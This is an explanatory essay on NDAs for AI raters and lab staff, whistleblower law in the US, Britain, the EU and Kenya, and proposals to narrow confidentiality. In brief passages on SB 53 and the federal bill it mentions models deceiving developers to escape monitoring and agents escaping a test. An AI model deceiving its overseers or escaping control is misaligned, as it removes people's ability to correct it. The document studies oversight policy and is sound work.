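If Claude chooses Bloomberg 600 times, it has a preference, but that preference could have come from the web pages in its first stage of training. She should repeat the test on a version of Claude from before the project, if Anthropic still offers one. A count near 600 there would mean the preference is older than the list. A count near 500 would mean something changed between the two versions, and the list would be one of a great many possible causes.

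Only Anthropic could settle this, by training the model twice from the same starting point, once with the Surge project's data and once without, and running the test on both versions. If the counts were 600 with the data and 510 without it, the project caused most of the preference. The cause might still be something in the project other than the list, such as the workers' own taste in newspapers. To isolate the list's effect, Anthropic would need to train a third version on the same tasks done by similar workers who were free to use any site.

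That would be an expensive way to investigate one line in a spreadsheet, and Anthropic would be unlikely to agree to it. The labelling test costs very little, and a result near 500 would be useful because it would suggest that, whatever Surge told its workers, the rule had no large effect on which of the two news organisations Claude prefers to cite.

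## When the law lets workers speak despite an agreement

A researcher cannot force Anthropic or Surge to open its training records, and an employee who copied them for her would be breaking a contract. But the law might protect him if he took the same records to the right authority. Even a valid confidentiality agreement cannot be enforced against certain reports, because legislators have decided that the public's interest in them comes first.

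### How a statute overrides a contract

A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from punishment, whatever the contract requires. Laws do this in several ways. Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 makes a clause void as far as it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, so a judge reads the contract as if it had an exception. California forbids some AI developers from writing such a clause. The American immunity for trade secrets leaves the clause in place but removes one of the grounds on which a company could sue. Bans on retaliation protect the worker's job, and a company that breaks one may have to pay compensation or reinstate the worker.

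The rest of the contract stays in force. If a rater sends a page of the guidelines to a regulator and the same page to a newspaper, the law may protect only the disclosure to the regulator. Many of these laws cover employees but not freelancers. Most apply only to reports of lawbreaking, so they may not cover a report about a rule that rewards reckless medical answers, which could hurt people without breaking any law.

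Even strong legal protection usually helps a worker only after the employer has retaliated. An American company can dismiss an employee on the day it learns of her report, and she then has to go to court or to an agency to show why it dismissed her.

### Taking a secret to the US government

Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret to report suspected lawbreaking. The official text on GovInfo covers disclosures made "in confidence" to a federal, state or local official, "either directly or indirectly", or to an attorney. People must make these disclosures only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also use the secret in a lawsuit if they file any document containing it under seal, so the public can't see it.

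Freelancers also have this immunity. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the statute counts contractors and consultants as employees and requires employers to mention the immunity in any contract that restricts confidential information. A company that omits the notice can still sue, but it can't collect extra damages or legal fees from that worker.

The TELUS contract leaves open whether a rater may show confidential material to her own lawyer, and the immunity partly answers that question. If she suspects that the guidelines break the law and wants advice on reporting them, TELUS cannot sue her under trade-secret law for showing them to her lawyer. It could still try to sue for breach of contract, which the immunity does not mention. American courts are often reluctant to enforce a promise to hide lawbreaking, but she would be relying on a judge's or arbitrator's view of public policy. The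 immunity also does not stop a vendor from closing her account.

A second federal rule, Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has been in force since 2011. It forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy company that the SEC fined $225,000 in 2023. Monolith's separation agreements let former employees report to the agency but made them give up any reward for doing so. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, and it treats a waiver of that money as an obstacle to reporting.

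OpenAI's exit release contained a waiver of the same kind. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the company made staff waive whistleblower rewards and get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that its ban on criticism had no exception for the SEC. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

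The allegation about rewards looks the strongest, given the fine in the Monolith case. The allegation about consent is harder to reconcile with the release that Vox published, which let former employees give information to government agencies. That allegation presumably rests on other contracts. A complaint is only an accusation, and the SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential.

The rule is narrower than AI staff might think, because it covers only reports that concern securities law. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous can rely on the rule if the company told investors the model was safe. She probably can't if the company told investors nothing about safety or described the danger accurately.

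### Talking about pay and working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to act together over their working conditions. That includes comparing wages, and it can include talking to a newspaper. An NDA may not take this right away. In McLaren Macomb (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer broke the law merely by offering departing staff a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. However, the board's majority changes with the presidency, and new majorities often reverse such rulings.

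If GlobalLogic's employees jointly told a reporter that they had too little time to check answers about medicine, the Act would probably protect them, because their workload is a working condition. It would be much less likely to protect a rater who gave the reporter the rule on what counts as a good medical answer, if she was not acting with or for her colleagues, because that rule concerns the product.

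The Act excludes independent contractors, who made up around a fifth of the raters in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey. Calling a worker a contractor does not make them one under the Act, because the board looks at how much control the company has over the work. But arguing that they are really an employee could be expensive for a freelancer bound by terms like those of TELUS. The Act also excludes supervisors, which could rule out someone who led a team, as Ricardo Levario did at GlobalLogic.

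California's Labor Code also bars employers from requiring employees to keep their wages or working conditions secret, although the rule on working conditions does not cover trade secrets. Since 2022, the state's Government Code has restricted clauses in employment and separation agreements that would stop employees from discussing conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. Employers must give departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement. OpenAI gave its staff seven days, which would normally include five business days, so the deadline that upset them may have been lawful.

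### Whom SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the first state law written for AI insiders. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its whistleblower section (reproduced in full by FindLaw) forbids these companies to make or enforce a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers. The employee may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

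A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the definitions on FindLaw. Those incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to injury or loss of property. They also include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

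It is unclear how many people this covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that anyone working on information security helps prevent theft of the weights, so a broad reading could cover much of a company's staff. A narrow reading might include only the safety team, or only the part of it that works on catastrophic risks. California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee, even one outside this definition, who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or to certain people inside the company. The table applies both laws to people who might know something about a model.

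| Person working in California | Protected for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law? | Protected for reporting a suspected breach of law? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee who tests for help with weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's information-security engineer | Probably | Yes |
| Developer's employee who writes rules on medical answers | Probably not | Yes |
| Rater employed by a vendor | No | Yes |
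| Freelance rater or safety tester | No | No |

The law's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors because legislators removed them from the bill. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this change along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) criticised these late amendments in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. According to LawAI, developers often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses. The exclusion therefore affects people who are likely to find dangers early. A contractor who works full time for one company could argue in court that she is really an employee.

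The threshold for a catastrophic risk is also high. The model must be able to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. LawAI observes that if a human directs the model to carry out a cyberattack, the risk does not count as catastrophic, however great the damage.

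A chatbot that gave thousands of people wrong doses of their medicine would therefore fall outside the definition, both because bad medical advice isn't on the definition's list and because the patients would die in separate incidents. If the employee who took medicine off the list of high-stakes domains warned the Attorney General of this danger, the law would protect her only if she reasonably believed that the company was also breaking a law.

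SB 53 helps her a little there because it imposes new legal duties on developers. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large frontier developer (annual revenue above $500 million) must also follow its published safety framework and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Any of its employees may report a breach, so a programmer with no safety duties could tell the Attorney General that her employer's public account of its testing is untrue. LawAI considers this the law's main success. It is probably more useful than the provision on catastrophic risk, because a false statement is much easier to recognise than a one-in-a-thousand chance of more than 50 deaths.

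### What happens if the company retaliates

Few employers admit to firing someone for raising a warning. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) cite an OpenAI safety executive who was fired in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the discrimination, and an outsider can't tell which account is right.

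SB 53 makes such cases easier to win. The employee must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask the court to award her lawyers' fees if she wins, and to halt the retaliation while the case continues. When deciding whether to halt it, the court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, so California law now recognises their silence as a harm, even though it is hard to measure. But the OpenAI executive's concerns, as reported, don't resemble any of the listed catastrophic risks, so she might have needed to suspect a breach of law to use these provisions.

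The main deterrent is a lawsuit by the employee, because the state's own penalty is trivial compared with these remedies. California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, which is about what a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every ten minutes.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone accused in the report. LawAI points out that an employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she had "reasonable cause to believe" what she reported. Someone with an honest but thinly supported worry could use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under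 this section if the company retaliated. The law doesn't expressly forbid a company from trying to identify her.

A protected report might also result in no action. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that involves no legal violation, according to LawAI, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee the same day. He argues that restrictive severance agreements and NDAs discourage AI workers from going to the federal government, including Congress, and 22 groups supported the bill in a joint letter, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from his office. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists six cosponsors from both parties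 and no later progress. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, tried a faster route by proposing nearly the same text as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and her co-authors thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The amendment would also cover contractors, so unlike SB 53 it could reach freelance raters and safety testers.

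Both versions would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. A similar standard has protected federal employees for decades, and courts have not required a catastrophe before applying it. The thousands of wrong doses could qualify. Sayidali and her co-authors imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that the company's agents might escape from a test and warned the government. It is unclear whether present law would have protected her, because the escape had not yet happened and might not have been illegal.

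According to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill would have a worker first complain to the Department of Labor and let her sue in federal court if the department did not act. She could get her job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive her rights or commit her to private arbitration of such disputes. The doubling matters because she might lose her case. A safety engineer on $300,000 a year who spends two years out of work loses $600,000. If she has an even chance of winning, ordinary back pay is worth an average of $300,000 to her, and double back pay $600,000. Only double back pay covers her expected loss, not counting legal costs and stress.

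Three newer bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a testing regime for advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of them would override stronger state laws, so the protections in California and New York would survive. New York's protections already cover contractors and apply to a danger to public health or safety even if it threatens only one person.

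### Britain's conditional route to the press

British law protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that it shows one of several kinds of wrongdoing and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The list in the Employment Rights Act 1996 includes crimes, breaches of legal duties, danger to anyone's health or safety, and the concealment of any of these. The Act sets no minimum number of victims, and the danger need not be illegal. A DeepMind researcher with evidence that a chatbot was recommending lethal doses would easily meet the requirement to show one of these kinds of wrongdoing.

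She could tell her employer, her lawyer or a "prescribed person", meaning a regulator or other official on a government list. The list is organised by subject and was not designed with AI in mind. The Information Commissioner deals with personal data, Ofcom with online safety, and the Health and Safety Executive with dangers to the public from people's work, which may or may not include dangers from a chatbot. A worker can also go to a Member of Parliament about any subject on the list.

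Unlike California's statutes, the Act can protect disclosure to a newspaper. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in the circumstances. Normally she must also have raised the matter with her employer or a prescribed person first, or have good reason to expect reprisals or the destruction of evidence if she does. She doesn't have to meet this last condition if the failure is exceptionally serious.

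The lifelong ban on criticism in some DeepMind contracts is therefore void where it would block such a disclosure, but it may still cover plain opinion. A former researcher who revealed test results about lethal doses could rely on the Act. One who wrote that Google had lost its moral compass would have to rely on Google's promise not to enforce the clause, because that statement gives no information about wrongdoing.

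On 24 November 2026 the British government announced new limits on NDAs, which take effect in January. According to *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), victims of crime will be free to speak to anybody, including the media, even if they have signed an NDA. In new agreements between workers and employers, confidentiality clauses will be void where the worker has suffered or witnessed harassment at work. The government plans to set out the next steps for freelancers next year.

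These changes do very little for workers who want to talk about a model. A researcher who has just signed a new contract won't have to meet the conditions of the 1996 Act to tell a newspaper that her manager harassed her, but she will still have to meet them to reveal that the manager hid a failed safety test.

### A non-disparagement clause in force

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, has asked the government to go further. She signed a severance agreement with the company, now Meta, and in March 2025 published a memoir, *Careless People*. In it, she claims that Meta worked with the Chinese government on censorship tools and that its products harmed teenagers. Meta says several of the book's claims are false.

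Within days of publication, Meta obtained an interim ruling from a private arbitrator under the severance agreement. The ruling bound Wynn-Williams but not her publisher, which was not a party to the agreement, so the book stayed on sale while she could not talk about it. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says she took legal advice before an event at the Hay literary festival in Wales this year and then sat on stage in silence. She could face heavy penalties for speaking about the company. She is suing Meta over the restrictions, and Meta calls the case a ploy to sell more copies.

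The arbitrator could enforce the promise without deciding whether the book was true, whereas a defamation suit would have put Meta's dealings with China before a court. The clause did not keep her from speaking to legislators, and in April 2025 she testified before a US Senate subcommittee about the same dealings she could not discuss with her readers.

In the Orwell lecture in November 2026, Wynn-Williams said she could not discuss her own case, and argued that AI insiders need protection from such contracts because "the people who know are on the inside". She wants the British limits to apply to agreements that people have already signed, but the rule on workplace harassment, as announced, covers only new ones.

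Not every company goes as far as Meta. In *I work with people considering breaking their NDA to tell a story*, Steinhorn (2024) recounts how Alexandra Abrams breached her severance terms in 2021 by criticising conditions at the space company Blue Origin. The company sent a letter demanding the return of nearly $50,000 but took no further action. Steinhorn suggests that companies with something to hide are reluctant to sue because lawsuits create a public record that reporters can search. OpenAI's exit release and the TELUS contract both send disputes to private arbitration, which removes much of that risk.

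### Europe and Kenya

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act, and has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect a year earlier. During that year, an employee who reported a breach of those duties could rely on the Directive only if the conduct also broke another law it covered, such as data protection rules.

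The Directive reaches further down the supply chain than SB 53. It covers the self-employed and people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, so a freelance rater in Lisbon could have the same protection as a developer's employee in Paris. No agreement can waive that protection. She may report to a national authority or to the European Commission's AI Office, which has a secure online form. She can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, usually three months, or at once if she has good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. But she must be reporting a breach of law, so the Directive does not cover reports about a lawful rule that merely produces bad medical answers.

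Kenyan law gives data workers more protection on paper than the fear at the Data Labelers Association might suggest. Section 16 of the Access to Information Act 2016 bars anyone from penalising a person, in employment or under another contract, for disclosing confidential information in the public interest. A freelance labeller could therefore invoke it, whereas most American contractors have no comparable protection at home. The Act treats disclosure to a law enforcement agency or an appropriate public body as in the public interest, and it counts dangers to public health and safety as a matter of public interest. Parliament has debated a dedicated whistleblower law for years.

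The right can be hard to enforce if the company that closes the labeller's account has no office in Kenya or its contract requires arbitration abroad. One precedent gives her some hope. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for the vendor Sama, sued both Sama and Meta in 2022, and Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the case could go ahead. If that reasoning extends to annotation work, a developer could not avoid a Kenyan court by hiring through a vendor. A labeller earning a few hundred dollars a month would still need someone to pay for the lawsuit.

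### The same disclosure by four people

The differences are easiest to compare using one hypothetical disclosure. A large developer based in California states publicly that its new chatbot gives no useful help to people trying to make biological weapons. Four people have seen test results in which it gives expert-level help: a rater in Nairobi, a freelance rater in the United States, a safety engineer employed by the developer in California, and a researcher at its London office. All four have signed NDAs and reasonably believe that the results are genuine. They therefore have evidence of a grave danger and of a false statement that SB 53 prohibits.

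| Speaker | To a regulator | To a newspaper | To a private outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi rater | Protected on paper in Kenya | Arguable in Kenya, if a court accepts the public interest | Arguable, as for a newspaper |
| US freelance rater | Immune from trade-secret claims, but could lose her account | Not protected | Not protected |
| California safety engineer | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
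| London researcher | Protected if the subject is within the regulator's remit | Protected if she meets the conditions | Protected on the same conditions |

The American freelancer would be slightly better protected in some circumstances. In New York, she would also have protection from retaliation. If the developer had repeated its false statement to investors, Rule 21F-17 would bar it from using her NDA to stop her from contacting the SEC. The Nairobi rater could write in confidence to California's Attorney General, since the trade-secret immunity covers any "individual", not just Americans. The immunity would protect her only from claims under American trade-secret law.

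If the London researcher's employer has a whistleblowing procedure that lets staff take concerns to a named evaluator, she can also use that route. British law treats a disclosure to that evaluator as one made to the employer, so she need not meet the stricter conditions for going to outsiders.

The safety engineer has the best legal remedies if she goes to the Attorney General, but SB 53 gives her none if she calls a reporter. LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. A journalist would have a better chance of getting these test results lawfully in London.

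### Disclosure to private evaluators

The last column of the table is relevant to the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026. Nolan quotes comments on their case that Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, made before the researchers had given their side. He wrote that whistleblowers in California are protected when they report to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not when they disclose information to "private third parties or the press". He knew of no law that protected disclosures to an outside AI safety organisation and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one. He added that the dismissals could still have been wrong.

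His reading fits the text of both California statutes, which list the permitted recipients and do not include evaluators. A lawyer might argue that the word "indirectly" in the trade-secret immunity covers an employee who gives material to an evaluator, if the evaluator then passes it to an official in confidence. That argument would be risky to rely on, and it would not prevent a dismissal. An employee whose job includes answering an evaluator's questions does not need a whistleblower law as long as she stays within her instructions. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's contact for METR, says he believed he was staying within his.

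OpenAI employees had a protected way to report suspected lawbreaking at the time. Nolan reports that in the week of the dismissals, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Section 1102.5 also covers employees who give information about suspected lawbreaking to a public body conducting an investigation. An OpenAI researcher who thought the company had illegally concealed an incident could have sent Bonta's office the material that would have been risky to send to METR.

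The best argument for leaving the law as it is is that officials can demand documents and must follow rules on handling them, whereas anyone can found a safety organisation. If the law protected disclosure to any such organisation, an employee could lawfully give a plan of the company's network to a group with poor security or ties to a competitor.

The argument for wider protection starts with officials' limited expertise. LawAI thinks that both the Attorney General and the state office that receives incident reports need more specialists to judge AI risks. An evaluator such as METR may understand a test result within an hour and may have seen the same problem at another company. It also depends on insiders to learn whether a developer has withheld relevant information. The law could meet much of the objection by protecting disclosures only if the developer has engaged the evaluator, the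 disclosure concerns the subject under investigation, and the evaluator has a duty to keep it confidential. Disclosures to anyone else who claimed to be a safety researcher would remain unprotected, but a developer could no longer punish its staff for answering questions from an evaluator it had engaged.

The need for legal protection is growing because the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Under the bills now before Congress, whether SB 53 protects a worker who warns a model tester would depend on whom the tester works for. Hashim and colleagues say the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. A covered employee in California who warned one of them about a catastrophic risk would be protected because she was speaking to a federal authority. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act rely instead on independent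 verification organisations. Unless Congress added protection for talking to these organisations, an engineer who gave one of their testers the same warning without her employer's permission would have no more protection under SB 53 than if she had called a newspaper.

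## The reasons for confidentiality and proposals to narrow it

The law overrides confidentiality agreements only in certain cases, so what raters and staff may say depends mostly on the contracts companies write. Companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential, but each reason covers only certain information, and a ban on criticism needs a different kind of reason.

### Competitors, attackers, users and raters

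A developer may spend months finding out which instructions get useful ratings, and a competitor with a copy could adopt them in an afternoon. NDAs also help a company preserve its legal rights, because American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that let everyone talk freely could lose the right to sue a competitor that stole its methods. Some people also defend confidentiality on safety grounds, arguing that if AI is already advancing too fast, publishing a method that speeds up everyone's research makes that worse.

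These arguments justify less secrecy than most NDAs require. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, defines trade secrets as information about how a company's systems work that would help another organisation replicate them, reducing the company's competitive advantage. He contrasts this with "confidential information", which can mean anything the company has not published. He imagines a company whose staff openly tell each other that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee who revealed this would probably break her NDA, even though the information would not help a competitor build anything.

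A vendor's pay rates are commercially sensitive because a competitor could use them to outbid it for workers. But workers would benefit from that competition, and American labour law already gives most employees the right to compare wages.

Security is a stronger reason, since a company can't take back a network diagram once an attacker has it. It can also justify keeping quiet about facts that look harmless. METR (2026), which tests unreleased models, warns its staff that confirming they do not have access to something can reveal information by exclusion. If a METR researcher said he wasn't testing a model for Google, Meta or Anthropic, and then declined to answer about OpenAI, the listener would know it was OpenAI, so he has to decline to answer about all four.

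METR sorts information into six levels of secrecy, from public to known only within one project. It limits knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". It shares its own methods more widely inside the organisation and eventually publishes much of that work.

Users' privacy is the best reason for a confidentiality duty that never expires. A person who told ChatGPT about her divorce did not agree to let a rater repeat it, and neither the rater nor OpenAI can agree on her behalf. But her privacy justifies permanent secrecy only for the contents of her chat and anything that could identify her.

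Raters may also need protection, because someone who marks answers about terrorism or abortion could face harassment if her name became public. But the vendor holds the list of names, so it has most of the responsibility for protecting them. When Scale AI exposed contractors' email addresses, the contractors' NDAs didn't protect them. A rater shouldn't name a colleague without asking, but she can decide whether to give her own name to a reporter.

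### Would people game published guidelines?

If a developer published its guidelines on weapons, someone who wanted help with a bomb could learn how general a question has to be to get an answer, and word theirs accordingly. Companies might also rewrite their websites to resemble whatever raters accept as good evidence.

Google has taken a similar risk since 2013, when it published the guidelines for people who rate its search results. Website owners have reason to game them, because a higher position brings customers. Google (2015) said it published them to be transparent and to help webmasters understand what it looks for in a page. But Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) says Google gave up keeping them confidential because they kept leaking.

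Google says that in a typical test, a rater compares results from the current search engine with those from a version with a proposed improvement, and judges how well each set answers the query. The ratings help Google decide whether its systems are working well, but don't directly affect where any page appears. A website owner can therefore learn from the guidelines what Google is aiming for, but not how to reach the top of the results. In May 2026 John Mueller of Google reminded people that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking".

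Some sites surely game the guidelines anyway. A health site could invent a doctor to sign its articles after reading that raters value expertise. Google has not said how often this works, so its experience is weak evidence of how common gaming is, but better evidence that a company can tolerate it. Google has kept the guidelines public for thirteen years, and the September 2025 edition ran to 182 pages, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025).

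The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because ratings of search results measure a change to the system, whereas ratings of a chatbot's answers can train the reward model, so the rules behind them have a more direct effect. But someone seeking a forbidden answer can already try hundreds of wordings on the chatbot and see immediately which ones work, so published guidelines would mainly save them time. That is enough reason to withhold the worked examples on weapons and cyberattacks, but not the rule on headaches, since a patient who worded a question to take advantage of that rule would only get a more useful answer.

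Google already publishes some instructions for rating AI output. The 2025 edition of those instructions added examples for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. Yet Google cited safety and security when it declined to disclose its instructions for Gemini. The company may have good reasons to treat the two products differently, but fear that people would game published instructions can hardly be the whole explanation.

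### Trust between colleagues, and the ban on criticism

A researcher who suspects that a safety test is broken should be able to say so in a meeting before she is sure. If she expects her remark to appear in a newspaper, she may keep it to herself, and the company will find its mistake later or not at all. This is a good reason to forbid people to repeat who said what in internal discussions, but a poor reason to hide the outcome if the test was broken and the company released the model anyway.

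Managers' need to confide in staff is the reason that comes closest to supporting a ban on criticism, since they may not confide in people who might later attack them. But a duty not to repeat confidences already addresses that worry. A former employee can call a medical rule the company has published reckless without revealing anything said in confidence.

METR's rules suggest a better argument, that even an opinion could give away what unreleased models can do. Its staff may comment on developers using only public information, and should avoid sweeping statements. They may say that a company's safety framework lacks a component METR recommends. Except in official communication, they should not say that no company has a model that comes close to doing a certain task, because listeners would assume that a METR researcher had seen unreleased models. The same goes for developer staff. If the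 engineer who tests a model says she would never let her mother use it, people will guess at the test results.

But praise can reveal as much as criticism. An engineer who says she would trust the model with her mother's life has also hinted at the results. METR's rule covers both favourable and unfavourable remarks, while a non-disparagement clause covers only unfavourable ones, so the clause makes little sense as a way of protecting information. It also has a drawback for the company because, as Saunders puts it, "employee praise rings hollow" if staff can only praise it in public.

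A promise not to criticise is easier to defend when it settles a particular dispute. Suppose a manager and an employee have accused each other of bullying, and both would rather drop the matter than go to court. Each could promise not to discuss it for two years, with an exception for safety, and the company could pay the employee for agreeing. The clauses in OpenAI's exit papers and DeepMind's employment contracts did not settle any dispute and were standard terms with no end date.

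### The Right to Warn letter

The best-known proposal for loosening these contracts came from inside the industry. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that insiders are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, and that "broad confidentiality agreements" stop them. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

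1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or similar benefits.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let them raise such concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
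4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

The companies have made the most progress on the first principle. OpenAI released most former staff from its ban on criticism, while Anthropic and Google promised not to enforce their own bans in certain cases. The letter's wording leaves much the same gap as Anthropic's promise, because "risk-related" criticism may not include objections to a military contract.

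On the second principle, Saunders describes a bad channel as a phone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling and may prefer to keep an embarrassing problem quiet. In his good example, a report goes to every board member, any relevant regulator and a technical expert in a government body, all at once. If an independent organisation received the reports, it would have to keep the details secret, but it could announce that it had received several and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a certain issue. This would warn the public without revealing the company's secrets, though people would have to trust the organisation without seeing the evidence.

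The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee could decide for herself that the other routes had failed. The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first. In Saunders's example, a company promises to answer within 30 days, and an employee who hears nothing by then talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as she can. But a company could send an empty answer on day 29, or release the dangerous model on day 10. Someone other than the company and the employee would have to judge whether an answer was good enough, so the fourth principle works much better if the independent organisation described in the second principle exists.

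Raters would get little from the letter. Its principles protect a company's "current and former employees", but most raters work for vendors or for themselves. The trade secret exception could also defeat the third principle for raters, since a developer might call any line of its guidelines a trade secret.

### A narrower NDA for raters

Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee want annotation workers' NDAs to protect only proprietary data, with no ban on talking about working conditions. They also want all workers to be able to organise, get mental health care and speak without fear of retaliation. The word "proprietary" is the weak point, because a company could apply it to nearly every document it owns, and a list of what is protected would be harder to broaden.

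Here is an invented broad clause that resembles the terms in the TELUS contract:

> The Contributor shall not disclose to any third party any non-public information received from the Company or its customers.

A narrow version might read:

> The Contributor shall not disclose (a) anything that could identify a user or, without consent, another worker; (b) passwords, network details or similar information that would help someone break into a computer system; (c) information about a model that its developer has not yet released; or (d) guidelines or examples that the Company has marked "restricted", with a written reason, because they would help someone misuse a model or build a copy of it. Duties (b) to (d) end when the information becomes public, by whatever route. Despite (c) and (d), the Contributor may discuss with anyone her pay, hours, time limits and training, the effects of the work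 on her health, and the name of the customer. She may tell a health professional, lawyer or union representative whatever they need to know to help her, as long as she does not identify a user. Nothing in this agreement limits reports to public authorities.

The table compares what a rater bound by each clause could tell a reporter, leaving aside any law that overrides the contract.

| Statement to a reporter | Broad clause | Narrow clause |
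|---|---|---|
| "I get three minutes for each answer." | Forbidden | Allowed |
| "I earn $15 an hour." | Forbidden | Allowed |
| "The customer is Google." | Forbidden | Allowed |
| "I have to prefer 'see a doctor' to a useful answer about headaches." | Forbidden | Allowed once the model is out |
| "These are the questions about explosives that it still answers." | Forbidden | Forbidden if marked "restricted" |
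| "A user in Leeds told the chatbot about her divorce, and her name is…" | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "The rule on the company's website is reckless." | Allowed | Allowed |

Nobody can list every secret in advance, so the company may leave something out under the narrow clause, while the broad one makes the rater guess what the company might mind. The company is better placed to bear the risk of a mistake because it has lawyers and can add items to the list later.

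A more serious worry is that vendors would mark everything "restricted". Requiring a written reason should discourage this a little, because a manager would have to explain how disclosing a rule on headaches could help anyone build a bomb or copy a model. But a rater who thinks the reason is nonsense would still take a risk by ignoring the label. She would need a way to appeal, which few vendors are likely to offer unless their customers insist.

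Developers would have to agree to the change, because a vendor can't give away its customers' secrets. Amazon already checks whether its recommended vendors use NDAs and could check for the exceptions at the same time.

### Publishing the guidelines and the complaint procedures

If developers published their rater guidelines, raters would not need to leak them. But a company can publish less than it seems to, as Google did when it first released its search guidelines. Search Engine Land's *Google Gutted Its Search Quality Rating Guidelines For Public Release* compared the earlier text with the public version. Among other changes, Google had removed a section called "Releasing Tasks" and added a sentence telling raters that their work does "not directly impact" search rankings. Readers who had only the public version could not have spotted these changes. A developer that has to cut something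 could at least mark the cut and explain it.

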